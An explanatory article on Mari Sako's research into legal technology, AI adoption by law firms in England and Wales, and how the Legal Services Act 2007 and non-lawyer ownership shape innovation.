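# Mari Sako on technology, innovation and the regulation of legal services

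## Who is Mari Sako, and how are legal services regulated in England and Wales?

Mari Sako is an economist and Professor of Management Studies at the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School. She studies how firms divide up work, including which parts they keep and which they buy in, and since the 2010s she has applied that interest to lawyers. Much of her recent research concerns legal technology (lawtech), meaning technology that supports, supplements or replaces traditional ways of delivering legal services, from e-signatures to artificial intelligence. Most of it is joint work, chiefly with John Armour, a professor of law and finance at Oxford, and Richard Parnham, an Oxford researcher in management studies. They mainly study England and Wales, where the rules on legal business are unusually permissive. Non-lawyers may own law firms there, and anyone may sell many kinds of legal help.

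### From car plants to law firms

Sako earned a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in 1981 and a doctorate in economics from the University of London in 1990. She taught industrial relations at the London School of Economics from 1987 and moved to Oxford in 1997, according to the Waseda Institute for Advanced Study's *酒向 真理* (her name in Japanese). In the 1990s and 2000s she worked for the International Motor Vehicle Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewing managers and workers at carmakers and their suppliers in Japan, Europe and the United States. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Mari Sako*, her later work on professionals grew partly out of this fieldwork on lean production and quality control.

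Sako next studied outsourcing. An older Oxford profile, also titled *Professor Mari Sako*, gives her conclusion that outsourcing works best as a strategic decision central to a company's restructuring, and worst as a reaction to fashion. By then she was studying how cost pressure pushed companies to outsource work and send it offshore. According to Creative Destruction Lab's *Mari Sako*, in 2016 and 2018 she worked with the research institute of the information company Thomson Reuters to study alternative legal service providers, companies that sell legal work outside the traditional law firm.

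Sako still models legal work on the car plant. In a talk printed in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Services* (Steffek and Sumida, 2025), she compares many of today's lawyers to the early twentieth-century craftsman who might build a whole car alone. She proposes an assembly line instead. If a firm wants to predict which contract clauses will cause disputes, lawyers, process experts and project managers first specify what the system has to do. Data scientists then design a model. The team chooses the data, checks that they are secure and intact, and labels them so that the model can learn. The machine then generates its predictions, which is the only step it performs entirely alone. People review the predictions, and may adjust the labels or the algorithm and repeat the process. Finally, a lawyer uses the result to advise the client.

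On this account, AI takes over tasks, and what happens to a job depends on the tasks in it. Sako says lawyers can also be consumers of AI, who use its output to give better advice, or producers, who help to build and correct it. Producers usually work in multidisciplinary teams, where lawyers work daily with data scientists, project managers or other non-lawyers. She did not claim that this distinction suits every kind of legal work, and said her analysis fitted corporate clients best.

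Cost also limited where these tools could be used. Parnham, Sako and Armour (2021), in *AI-assisted lawtech*, explained that the machine-learning tools of the time needed a person to tag examples, such as clauses naming the courts that will hear a dispute, before the software could find more of them. That made the tools useless for bespoke or low-volume work, and sometimes it was cheaper to have people read the documents. This limit has weakened since large language models reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. These models can find such a clause from a plain instruction, so people often no longer need to label examples, though they still review the results.

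### The Legal Services Act 2007

Once legal work is split into tasks, it matters a great deal who may lawfully do each one and who may own the firm that combines them. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007, which set up the present system of regulation, governs both. The Act followed a 2004 review by Sir David Clementi, whose terms of reference included promoting competition, innovation and the consumer interest. Sako and Parnham (2021) point out in *Technology and Innovation in Legal Services* that Clementi's report never made clear what it meant by innovation.

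The system has two tiers. The Legal Services Board (LSB), which took on most of its powers in January 2010, oversees the bodies that regulate individual lawyers. It approves changes to their rules, assesses their performance, and can direct, censure or fine them. According to the UK government's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), there are nine of these approved regulators, together responsible for more than 197,000 lawyers. The LSB is small, with a budget of £5.7 million in 2025–26, which it recovers through a levy on the regulators.

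The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), one of the frontline bodies in the lower tier, regulates solicitors and most law firms. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, is formally the approved regulator, but it has to leave regulation to the SRA because the Act separates regulating a profession from representing its interests. Barristers, licensed conveyancers, notaries and several smaller professions have their own regulators.

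What surprises most newcomers is how little legal work the Act confines to these professions. It sets out a short list of reserved legal activities, the tasks that only authorised people may carry out for clients. There are six:

- appearing for a client in court
- conducting litigation
- preparing certain documents, chiefly for transfers of land
- preparing the papers for probate, which confirms an executor's authority to deal with a dead person's estate
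- notarial work
- administering oaths

Separate statutes regulate a few other areas, such as immigration advice. Outside these limits, a business with no lawyers may advise on an employment dispute, draft a contract or sell a chatbot that does either.

Wills show how odd the boundary between reserved and unreserved work can be. The LSB investigated the harm that customers suffered from will-writing services and in early 2013 recommended making will-writing a reserved activity. The Lord Chancellor refused, and the Legal Services Board's *Annual Report and Accounts for the Year Ended 31 March 2013* (2013) records the board's disappointment. An unregulated company may therefore charge for writing a will but not for preparing the probate papers. The customer's protection depends on the seller as well as the task. The SRA's rules also cover the unreserved work of a solicitors' firm, so a client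 with a badly drafted will can go to the Legal Ombudsman and is protected by the firm's compulsory insurance. The client of an unregulated will-writer must rely on general consumer law and any insurance the company chose to buy.

The Act also allowed non-lawyers to co-own and co-manage law firms licensed as alternative business structures (ABSs). Some of the frontline regulators grant these licences. By early April 2013, the SRA had issued around 115 and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers 22. Most American states still follow a professional rule that bars non-lawyers from owning or controlling law firms or sharing in lawyers' fees. Sako and her co-authors use this contrast to ask whether outside ownership changes how firms adopt technology.

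The framework may not last in its present form. In the 2026 review he led for the Ministry of Justice, Richard Lloyd found that the LSB had "lost its way in recent years" and that its oversight had left consumers less well protected than they might have been. Many people consulted for the review noted that the Act does not explicitly reflect the growth of AI and lawtech. Lloyd recommended that the ministry fully review legal regulation by 2029, including what should be regulated, with a view to a new framework in the next Parliament. Until then, the 2007 rules under which Sako did her research still apply.

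### Her work with the regulators

Sako has had links with both tiers. At the LSB she was a member of the Research Strategy Group, which advised on research and had no regulatory powers. Under the LSB's *Research strategy* (2010), the group was to steer the research programme, challenge its methods and recommend an annual research budget. The board approved the priorities and the budget. The group's members came from the LSB's staff and board, its consumer panel, the frontline regulators and universities. Independent members were to serve for two years.

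Her biographies mention the membership without dates. *Background to the market evaluation work stream* (Cross, 2015) shows that the group was still active in October 2015, when it was due to consider how the LSB would measure the effects of the 2007 Act. Sako's service had ended by late 2019, when the trade news site Legal Futures reported in *Government funds study of people behind legaltech* that she had "previously" advised the LSB through the group, on matters such as the remit of the Act and how to measure quality. Nothing in the public record suggests that she had a larger role there.

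Supporting the adoption of legal technology was one of the SRA's priorities for 2020–23, and it commissioned an Oxford team led by Sako to study the market from the providers' side. Between December 2020 and May 2021, the team conducted 50 interviews and a survey that drew 891 valid responses from SRA-regulated firms. Sako and Parnham published the results in July 2021. The SRA set the questions and, according to the acknowledgments, gave extensive guidance throughout, so the study focuses most on matters the SRA could act on.

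She also has ties to the industry. Stanford Law School's *Mari Sako* lists her as a member of the advisory board of the Thomson Reuters Legal Executive Institute, and Thomson Reuters sells legal technology. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't discredit the findings.

### The publications and their dates

The SRA study grew out of a larger programme, Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law, which Armour led and which had £1.2 million of public research money. The programme opened with a conference at Saïd Business School in March 2019. Armour and Parnham (2019) reported on the conference in *Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law Launch Conference*. Lawyers, economists, computer scientists and education researchers took part in the programme, and its partners included the Law Society, Thomson Reuters and two large City law firms, Allen & Overy and Slaughter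 and May. A second public grant, of £213,000, paid for a study of the people behind lawtech start-ups, which was to run until March 2021.

The main publications appeared between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 Armour and Sako published an article on AI and business models in legal services. A business model is how a firm creates value for its clients and profits from doing so. They compared the traditional model of bespoke advice with three others: running legal processes efficiently for a fixed fee, selling technology, and consulting. The SRA report followed in July 2021 and the programme's white paper on law firms in December. Armour, Parnham and Sako published "Augmented Lawyering" as a journal article in 2022. According to Legal Futures' *Augmented lawyering*, they argued that law firms' main difficulties with AI lay in strategy, recruitment and professional boundaries, not in a shortage of money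 to invest. In 2023 Armour and Sako published a book chapter on whether lawtech could help small legal practices compete on equal terms with large ones.

Steffek and Sumida published Sako's talk in February 2025, but she gave it around the start of 2021, because she describes a survey that ran from November 2019 to January 2020 as having taken place "about a year ago". The 2023 chapter was also circulating as a working paper in 2021. Nearly everything in this list therefore rests on evidence from before ChatGPT, and "AI" in it mostly means software that learned from labelled documents or followed a decision tree. The talk is good evidence of what Sako thought in 2021, but not of what she thought about large language models.

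### PeopleLaw and BigLaw

The later work distinguishes throughout between PeopleLaw, the part of the legal market that serves individuals and small businesses, and BigLaw, which serves large corporate clients. Sako credits the term PeopleLaw to Bill Henderson, an American legal scholar. Her research began on the corporate side. By the time of the talk, she and Armour were extending it to clients who know little about the law they are paying for, unlike a corporation with its own legal department.

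Using the Law Society's figures for law-firm turnover, Sako and Parnham report that consumer work fell from around 50% of revenue in 1997–98 to 20% in 2016–17. Over that period, law firms went from earning about as much from consumer work as from business work to earning a quarter as much.

These figures sort revenue by area of law, which only approximates the type of client, and they leave out unregulated providers. They also show the consumer side's share of revenue rather than the amount it earned. If total revenue grew two and a half times over those nineteen years, the consumer side earned the same amount in cash at the end as at the beginning. The 2007 Act cannot have started the decline, because the period begins a decade before it. The Act also does not seem to have produced a distinctive English recovery. Legal Futures' *Price transparency "unlikely to inform decisions"*, a report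 on the 2023 chapter, puts PeopleLaw at only about a quarter of law-firm turnover in both the UK and the United States, and the United States had no comparable reform.

The split matters to Sako because government has different goals for the two sides. It wants corporate law firms to compete internationally and citizens to have access to justice. She and Parnham asked whether cheaper technology might narrow the gap, and whether regulators could help methods spread from one side to the other. The economics of the assembly line make that harder. Sako expected corporate clients to keep paying for a trusted human adviser to interpret the machine's output, but she and Armour wrote in 2023 that keeping a lawyer in the loop may be prohibitively expensive in PeopleLaw.

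## What did her study for the Solicitors Regulation Authority find?

The study Sako led for the SRA covered the full range of firms the SRA regulates, most of them small. Sako and Parnham found that by spring 2021 most firms used everyday digital tools such as videoconferencing, but very few used AI. Firms serving individuals and small businesses reported the highest barriers to adopting more technology.

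### How the team gathered its evidence

On 23 March 2021 the SRA emailed the survey to 10,644 authorised signatories at the firms it regulates and to 299 freelance solicitors. It sent two reminders and closed the survey on 16 April. In all, 1,221 people responded and 891 finished the questionnaire, about 8% of those invited.

The low response rate could have biased the results, since people interested in technology may be more likely to answer questions about it. The sample matched the profession well by turnover and region but less well by firm age. Firms more than 20 years old made up 37% of the sample but 16% of the population. Just over half of the firms in the sample had a turnover below £400,000, and only 53 had more than £10 million, so the survey percentages mainly describe small firms.

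Of the team's 50 interviews, 32 were with legal practices. Most of these practices had a reputation for innovation in the legal trade press, so the interviews are better evidence of what a firm could do than of what a typical firm did. The team promised anonymity and did not tell the SRA which firms it had interviewed, which presumably made it easier for the firms to criticise their regulator.

The team also used two sources that did not depend on firms' own accounts. One was 891,630 online job postings in the UK legal sector from 2014 to 2020, collected by the analytics company Burning Glass Technologies. The other was a pair of databases on lawtech start-ups, used to study the start-ups' funding.

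### What firms used

The survey listed twelve kinds of technology. These are the results for ten of them, as percentages of all 891 respondents:

| Technology | Using | Planning to use | Not planning to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videoconferencing with clients | 87 | 5 | 8 |
| Storing data in the cloud | 66 | 11 | 23 |
| Practice management software | 62 | 10 | 29 |
| Legal research software | 50 | 10 | 40 |
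| Electronic signatures and verification | 37 | 25 | 37 |
| Online portals where clients can check progress | 15 | 21 | 63 |
| Websites that generate legal documents | 10 | 19 | 71 |
| Contract review software | 7 | 13 | 79 |
| Chatbots or virtual assistants | 6 | 14 | 80 |
| Data analytics with AI | 5 | 10 | 85 |

Yet only 37% of the same people said that their firm used "legal technology". The wording probably explains the gap. Before showing the list, the questionnaire gave its broad definition of legal technology, followed by four examples: automating documents, chatbots, interactive websites and AI. Advising clients over Zoom met the definition, but the examples suggested something more specialised. Many respondents evidently did not count Zoom. The reported adoption rate can therefore more than double depending on the wording of the question.

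The pandemic had increased the use of many of these tools. About half of the firms had increased their use of technology to manage work, and nearly half to deal with clients. Among firms that had changed something in the previous year, 90% expected all or most of the changes to last. The changes were mostly modest. 56% of firms had improved or increased their use of technology they already had, while 14% had introduced a new service. Two-thirds rated themselves at least somewhat innovative in offering new or improved services, which suggests that firms judged themselves generously, even though improvements counted as well as new services.

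### What held firms back

Sako and Parnham asked adopters (firms that used legal technology or planned to) and non-adopters separately about barriers. Among adopters, 58% said a lack of capital was a somewhat or very significant barrier, 50% said the same of a lack of staff expertise, and 45% of regulatory uncertainty or barriers. Non-adopters also cited a lack of capital most often (51%), followed by a lack of consumer appetite (50%) and technology not being a strategic priority (48%).

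Armour, Parnham and Sako argued in "Augmented Lawyering" that a shortage of money was not law firms' main difficulty with AI. The survey's result for capital conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the survey mostly reached small firms and asked about all legal technology, not only AI. Firms with large corporate clients were also much less likely to complain about capital.

Of the 179 people who answered a follow-up question about regulatory barriers, 70% chose client confidentiality and data protection, 63% chose professional indemnity insurance, and 44% chose not knowing whether wider rules and legislation allowed what they had in mind. The 70% who chose confidentiality and data protection make up 14% of the whole sample. Only 6% of all respondents said that SRA regulations had stopped them from changing a service or introducing technology.

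Firms were therefore more often unsure of the rules than blocked by them. The SRA's rules tend to set outcomes and leave firms to work out how to reach them. Over 400 respondents suggested what the SRA could do, and many asked for clearer guidance. One was tired of being told that "it is for us to decide what their rules mean". A large corporate firm wanted an SRA checklist for choosing technology but dreaded a new set of rules.

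An experiment within the survey suggests that regulatory advice would do no more than technical advice to encourage new services. Respondents imagined receiving a £100,000 government grant and advice from an expert. A random half could consult a regulatory expert and the others a technology expert. In both groups, about 21% chose to launch a new service and the rest preferred to improve an existing one. No group went without advice, so the experiment cannot show whether advice helps at all.

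In a second experiment, 56% said they would probably adopt a client portal if their clients were keen on it, compared with 46% if their main competitors had adopted it.

#### Insurers and software suppliers

The interview and survey findings matched most closely on insurance. Law firms regulated by the SRA must buy professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims arising from their mistakes. Under the SRA's minimum terms, these policies cover liabilities from "private legal practice". A firm that sold something other than advice, such as an online tool, could not be sure that this phrase covered what it sold.

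Sako and Parnham asked two specialist insurance brokers, who thought the terms looked broad but could not settle the question. The brokers advised checking with the insurer before launching anything unusual. Both also thought underwriters might need educating about the technology law firms were using. One technology company had postponed its application to become a regulated law firm because it was struggling to get cover.

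Few of the interviewed firms mentioned data protection as an obstacle, although it topped the survey's list of regulatory barriers. Some said secure portals and email software had reduced their risks. Most of the interviewed firms were innovative, so they may have already solved a problem that still worried others.

Sako and Parnham were surprised that some obstacles came from the software industry. Many law firms run their work through a case management system, and a new tool is much less useful if it cannot exchange data with that system. Some suppliers did not provide the necessary connections (application programming interfaces) or were slow to develop them. One small firm had put two or three projects on hold while it waited for its supplier. A long-established supplier complained that law firms were so hard to sell to that it had switched its focus to institutional clients.

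### How PeopleLaw firms differed

Firms with large business clients were more likely to have introduced new services and new technology in the previous year, and they faced lower barriers. Among adopters, 29% of those serving individuals called a lack of capital a very significant barrier, compared with 13% of those serving small businesses and 7% of those serving large ones. The shares calling regulatory uncertainty a somewhat or very significant barrier were 47%, 43% and 33%, respectively. A third of sole practitioners called a lack of expertise a very significant barrier, compared with 7% of partnerships.

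These differences were statistically significant, but the survey reached few large firms, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

PeopleLaw firms also had fewer products to choose from. A provider of employment law services looked for a system to offer its customers, found nothing suitable and built its own. Another small firm adapted a form-building plug-in for WordPress, a common website tool, to take on new clients. Building a system this way can be cheap, but it takes technical skill, which half of adopters said they lacked. The shortages of products and expertise therefore made each other worse.

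Government systems sometimes gave firms a reason to invest. In May 2021 the Ministry of Justice launched a portal where people injured in road accidents could bring low-value claims without a lawyer. Several firms built their own self-service tools to stay in that market, and some planned to reuse them elsewhere. The team found no similar incentive in employment law, where new tools were scattered and mostly served employers.

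### What job postings showed

The survey could not show whether firms were hiring people with technical skills, so the team turned to job postings. It counted a posting as requiring lawtech skills if the text contained any of a long list of keywords. The list included "machine learning" and "Python", but also "workflow", "testing" and "technology". Even with this broad definition, only 1–2% of postings for solicitors, barristers and judges qualified. For other jobs in the legal sector, the share ranged from 5% to 15% over the period. This fits Sako's account of multidisciplinary teams, in which lawyers don't need to become technical specialists.

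Postings that asked for lawtech skills also offered higher pay, about 13% more for solicitors and 25% more for paralegals. Both figures compare simple averages, without adjusting for location, seniority or type of firm, so they don't show how learning the skills would affect a person's pay. A large London firm, for example, might both pay more and ask for more software skills. The paralegal figure is based on only 178 postings that asked for lawtech skills. The solicitor figure covers all jobs classed as solicitor roles, and among postings titled simply "solicitor" the gap was under 3%. In the United States, postings for lawyers that asked for lawtech skills offered about a fifth less than those that didn't. Sako and Parnham suggested that the American bar might not value such skills as part of a lawyer's expertise, but they called for further investigation.

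Job postings show what employers say they want when they advertise online. They leave out internal promotions, jobs filled through personal contacts and the skills of existing staff, and they do not show whether anyone got the job. These gaps matter because, when firms wanted to innovate, 65% asked existing staff to work on it and only 15% recruited. A firm that bought software and trained its solicitors to use it would not appear in the data.

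The postings are even weaker evidence about the unregulated sector. There were about three times as many outside SRA-regulated firms as inside them, and Sako and Parnham concluded that the unregulated part of the market was growing faster. But a large number of postings does not by itself show fast growth. The "unregulated" group also included recruitment agencies, which may have been hiring for SRA-regulated firms, and firms under other legal regulators.

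### Other limits of the study

The survey took place a year into the pandemic, when remote working had made some tools unavoidable, so it is a poor guide to the normal pace of change. It covered only SRA-regulated firms, although the team also interviewed a few unregulated providers.

The study also relied on lawyers to say what clients wanted. Half of the non-adopters cited a lack of consumer appetite, but some interviewees reported high client use. One PeopleLaw firm said that 70% of its clients used its online platform, which saved it £120,000 a year in unbilled time. Another estimated that 70–80% of its clients used its service, while an employment law specialist reported only about 20%. These are the firms' own figures, but they suggest that demand depended heavily on the service.

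The survey came before ChatGPT and had no category for generative AI, which produces new text or other content on request. The 85% of firms that said they had no plans for "data analytics with AI" were answering about a narrower and more technical product than the AI tools lawyers use today.

### Where adoption stands now

The closest follow-up is the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation* (2025), carried out by the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy. It covered firms with up to four partners and a turnover of up to £400,000. In December 2024 and January 2025, 138 of them completed a survey, a response rate of 3%. Of these respondents, 14% used AI to automate tasks and 12% used generative AI. Most of the generative AI users had started within the past year, and about half of the respondents were not considering it.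 Even if the sample had been random, the true share using generative AI could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 18%, because the sample was so small.

Surveys from 2026 give far higher figures. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-year survey of 543 UK legal professionals, 94% had adopted generative AI. Clio's *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* put AI use at nearly nine in ten and reported that 70% of legal professionals had taken it up within the past year. Both companies sell software to lawyers. Their surveys also counted individuals, and a solicitor may try a chatbot without the firm having adopted it.

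The figures are lower for frequent use and for organisations' commitment to AI. Milburn (2026) reported in *UK law firms report higher AI usage and operational gains* that 31% of UK legal professionals used AI daily or as a core part of their work, and another 31% used it regularly. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* reported that 29% of organisations had built AI into their strategy and operations, up from 17% in January 2026. Legal research was the most common use, at 69%, followed by summarising documents at 62%.

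Together, these figures suggest that most UK lawyers now use AI in some way and that a smaller majority use it regularly. Much less is certain about the smallest firms. Rose (2026), in *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending*, reported that four in five small and medium-sized law firms had set aside money specifically for AI, but many of those firms may be much larger than the ones in the SRA's 2025 study.

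Several of the barriers from 2021 remained in 2025. Small firms most often named cost as their single biggest barrier to technology (25%). Half found it difficult to identify the right product, and 45% had difficulty fitting new technology into their existing systems. For AI, worries about risk outweighed cost. Among firms that did not use it, 51% cited data breaches or data protection, 48% quality and reliability, and 41% regulation or compliance. Insurance was not one of the listed answers, so the study did not measure whether that problem had eased.

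Lawyers still worry about AI's reliability as its use grows. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reported that 83% were concerned about mistakes and invented information. The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). The SRA's continuing investigations concerned inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. *Law firms and in-house teams face "AI governance gap"* (Hilborne, 2026) found that most firms had yet to govern their use of AI adequately.

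The return on the investment also remains uncertain. In 2021, the risk firms mentioned most often (56%) was that legal technology might bring no business benefits. In the 2025 study, 64% of small firms said technology had made them more efficient, but only 18% said more profitable. According to Law360's *UK Law Firms See AI Gains But Few Turn Them Into Profit*, the accountancy firm PwC found that almost two-thirds of the UK's top 100 law firms had implemented AI, and fewer than one in ten reported financial benefits.

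## Does letting non-lawyers own law firms lead to more use of AI?

Armour and Sako's theory suggests that it would. A firm owned entirely by its lawyers is better suited to selling advice than to building technology, so firms that can bring in other owners should find AI easier to adopt. Evidence from England and Wales only partly supports this. Alternative business structures (ABSs), which can have non-lawyer owners, reported more innovation than other firms. But the largest City of London firms remained partnerships owned only by lawyers, and nobody has shown that the ABS licence caused the difference in innovation.

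### From tasks to business models

In *AI-Enabled Business Models in Legal Services*, Armour and Sako (2020) distinguished three effects of AI on legal work. It replaces people in repetitive tasks, such as searching documents. It makes lawyers more productive at tasks it cannot do, such as bespoke advice. It also creates new tasks, because somebody has to specify, train and check the system, which usually takes a multidisciplinary team.

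Contract review during a takeover involves all three. Suppose a client wants to buy a company that has thousands of contracts. Some may contain change-of-control clauses, which can let the other side end the contract if the company changes hands. Going by the process in "Augmented Lawyering" and the accounts that large firms gave Parnham and colleagues, a firm using AI around 2020 would have worked roughly like this:

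1. Lawyers and project managers decide what the system must find, how many errors they can tolerate and what the work may cost.
2. Data scientists help to choose and test a tool. Suppliers often sold these tools as ready to use, but several firms found that they needed much more training.
3. The team collects the contracts and checks that it may use them. Paralegals, trainees or junior lawyers label examples of the clause.
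4. The software searches the remaining contracts.
5. Lawyers check the results in stages and feed their corrections back into the system.
6. A partner advises the client on what the clauses mean for the deal.

Before AI, the juniors would have searched the contracts themselves, often only a sample of them. The partner's job changes least, although the partner can now base advice on many more documents.

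Checking the results takes statistical as well as legal knowledge. Armour, Parnham and Sako give the example of a lawsuit with a million emails, of which 10,000 are relevant. Software that rejected every email would be 99% accurate but useless, because it would find none of the relevant ones. The team needs to know what share of the relevant emails the software finds, and a lawyer has to judge how many it can acceptably miss.

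All this preparation is expensive. One firm had seven people, six of them lawyers, spending half their time labelling data for a technology supplier. Once the system works, however, each extra document costs very little. AI of this kind therefore paid off at scale, which favoured business models other than bespoke advice:

| Business model | What the client buys | Usual pricing | Main source of profit | Form that fits best |
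|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advisory | Bespoke advice | By the hour | Trust and reputation | Partnership |
| Legal operations | An efficient, well-managed process | Fixed fee | Skill in managing processes and projects | Company |
| Legal technology | Software | Subscription or licence | Intellectual property and platforms | Company |
| Consulting | Advice on processes and technology | By the hour | Mixed legal and technical expertise | Less clear |

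In *Lawtech*, Armour and Sako (2023) added online marketplaces that match clients with lawyers. They thought legal operations mattered less in PeopleLaw, because small firms have few large processes to make more efficient.

### Why the new models suit a company

Armour and Sako explain the last column of the table through complements, which are practices that achieve more together than separately. Bespoke advice and a lawyers-only partnership are complements. The firm's main assets are its lawyers' skills and reputations, which investors' money cannot easily buy. Ownership gives senior lawyers a reason to stay and to check their juniors' work, and the juniors work hard because they hope to become partners. The partners usually make major decisions by consensus, which is manageable when they all have the same training.

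Consensus gets harder when the people who understand a decision come from several professions. A company can leave the decision to its board.

Partners also have less reason to invest for the long term. They share in the profits only until they leave, so a partner who plans to retire in three years gains nothing from a system that takes six to pay off. Shareholders, by contrast, can sell their shares at a price that reflects expected future profits. A company can also raise money from outside investors, whereas a partnership has to use its partners' profits or borrow, and lenders tend to avoid risky projects.

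Ownership also affects the careers a firm can offer. A data scientist can never become a partner in a lawyers-only partnership, but a company can offer them shares and a place in top management. One large firm told the Oxford team that young software specialists "normally don't want to join a law firm".

A law firm can avoid some of these problems without taking on outside owners. It can buy the technology, as most of the firms the team interviewed did. The firm then risks becoming dependent on a supplier, which may later raise its prices or sell directly to the firm's clients. Some firms therefore bought a stake in the supplier, as Slaughter and May did with the contract-review company Luminance. Others set up or bought a technology subsidiary.

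American firms can do all of this too. Their rules stop technology companies from owning law firms, but a law firm can still own a technology company, as the Californian firm Wilson Sonsini does with SixFifty. The American ban therefore leaves firms more ways to adopt AI than it might seem to.

It does rule out a structure like that of DWF, a British law firm that listed on the stock market in March 2019. DWF put its legal partnership under a parent company, sold shares in the parent to raise money for technology and other investments, and paid its partners partly in shares. Armour and Sako presented this as the most complete transformation then available. The private equity firm Inflexion bought DWF in 2023 and took it off the stock market.

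### Multidisciplinary teams and AI

Under the theory, lawyers who use AI should tend to work in multidisciplinary teams, and these teams should be rarer in law firms than in ordinary companies. The Oxford team tested both predictions in a survey of solicitors run with the Law Society between November 2019 and January 2020. According to Legal Futures' *Don't believe the hype*, the team sent the questionnaire to 10,000 randomly selected solicitors. Only 353 (about 3.5%) completed it, and solicitors interested in technology may have been more likely to respond.

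The researchers counted solicitors as working in a multidisciplinary team if they worked day to day with at least one project manager, process expert, data specialist or technology expert. Sako called this definition generous. By this measure, 48.5% of in-house lawyers worked in multidisciplinary teams, compared with 35.6% of law firm lawyers.

In the talk that Steffek and Sumida published, Sako said that 40.5% of lawyers in these teams used AI for due diligence, compared with 18.2% of all respondents. The second figure seems to be mislabelled, because Parnham and colleagues give 18.2% for law firms and 16.4% for all respondents. The 40.5% may also cover only law firms, since it equals 34 of the 84 law-firm lawyers in these teams. If so, only about 6% of law-firm lawyers outside these teams used AI for due diligence, a larger difference than Sako suggested.

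The gap is smaller when any use of AI is counted. Parnham and colleagues, who classed fewer lawyers as team members, found that 67% of lawyers in multidisciplinary teams used some form of AI, compared with 43% of other lawyers. The difference remained statistically significant after they allowed for seniority and training. But 60% of the lawyers who used AI did not work in such a team.

Sako stressed that this is a correlation and is weak evidence about causes. Working with a data scientist may lead a lawyer to use AI, but a firm may also buy AI first and then assemble a team to run it, or have both because its work involves huge volumes of documents.

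The evidence linking AI to the form of the firm is weaker. In their statistical analysis, Armour, Sako and Parnham found that lawyers in partnerships were significantly less likely than lawyers in corporations to work with non-lawyers or use AI. The raw figures don't show this so clearly. In-house lawyers were ahead in legal research and in a miscellaneous category, but law-firm lawyers were ahead in the other six uses of AI, including due diligence and contract analysis. A corporate legal department also differs from a law firm in more than ownership. It serves a single client and doesn't have to sell its services, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a law firm became a company.

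### What happened when firms could choose

Comparing ABSs with ordinary law firms is a more direct test, because they compete under the same regulator. In the SRA survey, 53% of ABSs had introduced new technology, compared with 33% of other firms, and 31% had introduced new services, compared with 13%. ABSs were also more likely to sell legal and non-legal services together (20%, compared with 6% of all firms).

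These differences are large, but the licence may not have caused them. A firm that already plans to build an online service has more reason to apply for a licence, and investors prefer firms with plans to grow. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow firms before and after they became ABSs and compare them with similar firms that did not. The survey questions covered technology in general, so the figures don't show that ABSs used more AI.

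By December 2020 the SRA had approved 1,089 ABSs, in a market of more than 10,000 law firms. About half of the ABSs had begun as ordinary law firms, and according to *Lawtech*, the vast majority of these were very small firms with individual clients. The theory predicts that outside capital will help these firms most. But an ABS licence does not always bring in capital, because a small firm might want one only to make its practice manager a co-owner.

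The largest firms made little use of the new freedom. Sako said in her talk that Clifford Chance, Linklaters and Freshfields were not considering it a decade after the reform. She thought they feared it would dilute their reputations and the value of their lawyers. "Augmented Lawyering", by Armour, Parnham and Sako, similarly argues that changes that make a firm more attractive to data scientists, such as sharing profits and control with them, may make it less attractive to the star lawyers its advice business depends on.

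Many of the lawyers interviewed also saw no need to change, because their firms were already very profitable. Sako predicted that firms that only used AI would stay partnerships, while those that wanted to produce AI services themselves would become alternative business structures (ABSs).

Outside ownership has done more to let new competitors in. The 2007 Act allowed the Big Four accountancy firms to expand into legal services in England and Wales, and in 2018 EY bought Riverview Law, which handled routine legal work for large corporations. Parts of the United States have started to follow. Arizona now licenses law firms with non-lawyer owners, and in 2025 it approved one owned by KPMG.

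### Comparing British and American start-ups

Armour and Sako used Crunchbase, a commercial database of private companies, to check whether outside ownership attracted investment in legal technology. If it did, the UK should have had an advantage over the US. By January 2021, legal technology start-ups in the UK had raised $853 million, compared with $5.98 billion in the US.

The raw totals are not very informative because the American market is so much bigger. The UK total is 14% of the American one, while the British legal market was about 17% of the size of the American market and the British economy about 13%. Relative to its size, Britain raised roughly as much as the United States.

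Britain did far better relative to its supply of venture capital. In 2020, according to the two countries' industry associations, venture capital investment was $2.29 billion in the UK, only 1.4% of the $164 billion invested in the US. This comparison is rough because it sets one year's investment against money that start-ups had raised over their lifetimes, and the associations may count investment differently. Still, the totals do not show that the British reform failed.

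Armour and Sako's comparison of individual cities is more informative. They studied 129 start-ups in London, New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and classed 41 as mainly serving PeopleLaw and 61 as mainly serving BigLaw. London's PeopleLaw start-ups raised much less money than its BigLaw start-ups, while in the American cities the two groups raised about the same. If outside ownership mattered most for PeopleLaw, London's PeopleLaw start-ups should have done especially well.

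With so few companies, one or two large investments could change the result. A more basic problem is that a start-up selling software is not a law firm, so outsiders may own it in either country. Its funding reflects investors' interest in legal technology, and only indirectly the effect of the rules on owning law firms. Investment in law firms themselves would be a better measure.

Armour and Sako concluded that regulatory reform "may be necessary but not sufficient" to meet more people's legal needs. The British experience supports the claim that reform is not sufficient, because the PeopleLaw share of the market kept shrinking and many legal needs went unmet after the rules changed. Armour and Sako attributed this partly to the difficulty of automating advice to people without legal training, which new owners cannot solve.

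The case that non-lawyer ownership is necessary is weaker. American start-ups raised plenty of money for PeopleLaw technology while nearly every state still banned outside ownership of law firms. Armour and Sako acknowledge this when they write that the stakes in the American debate may be lower than participants imagine.

### Is the obstacle money or people?

The SRA survey points to capital as the main barrier, while "Augmented Lawyering" points to the difficulty of recruiting, motivating and managing specialists. Both findings can be true because the two sources describe different firms.

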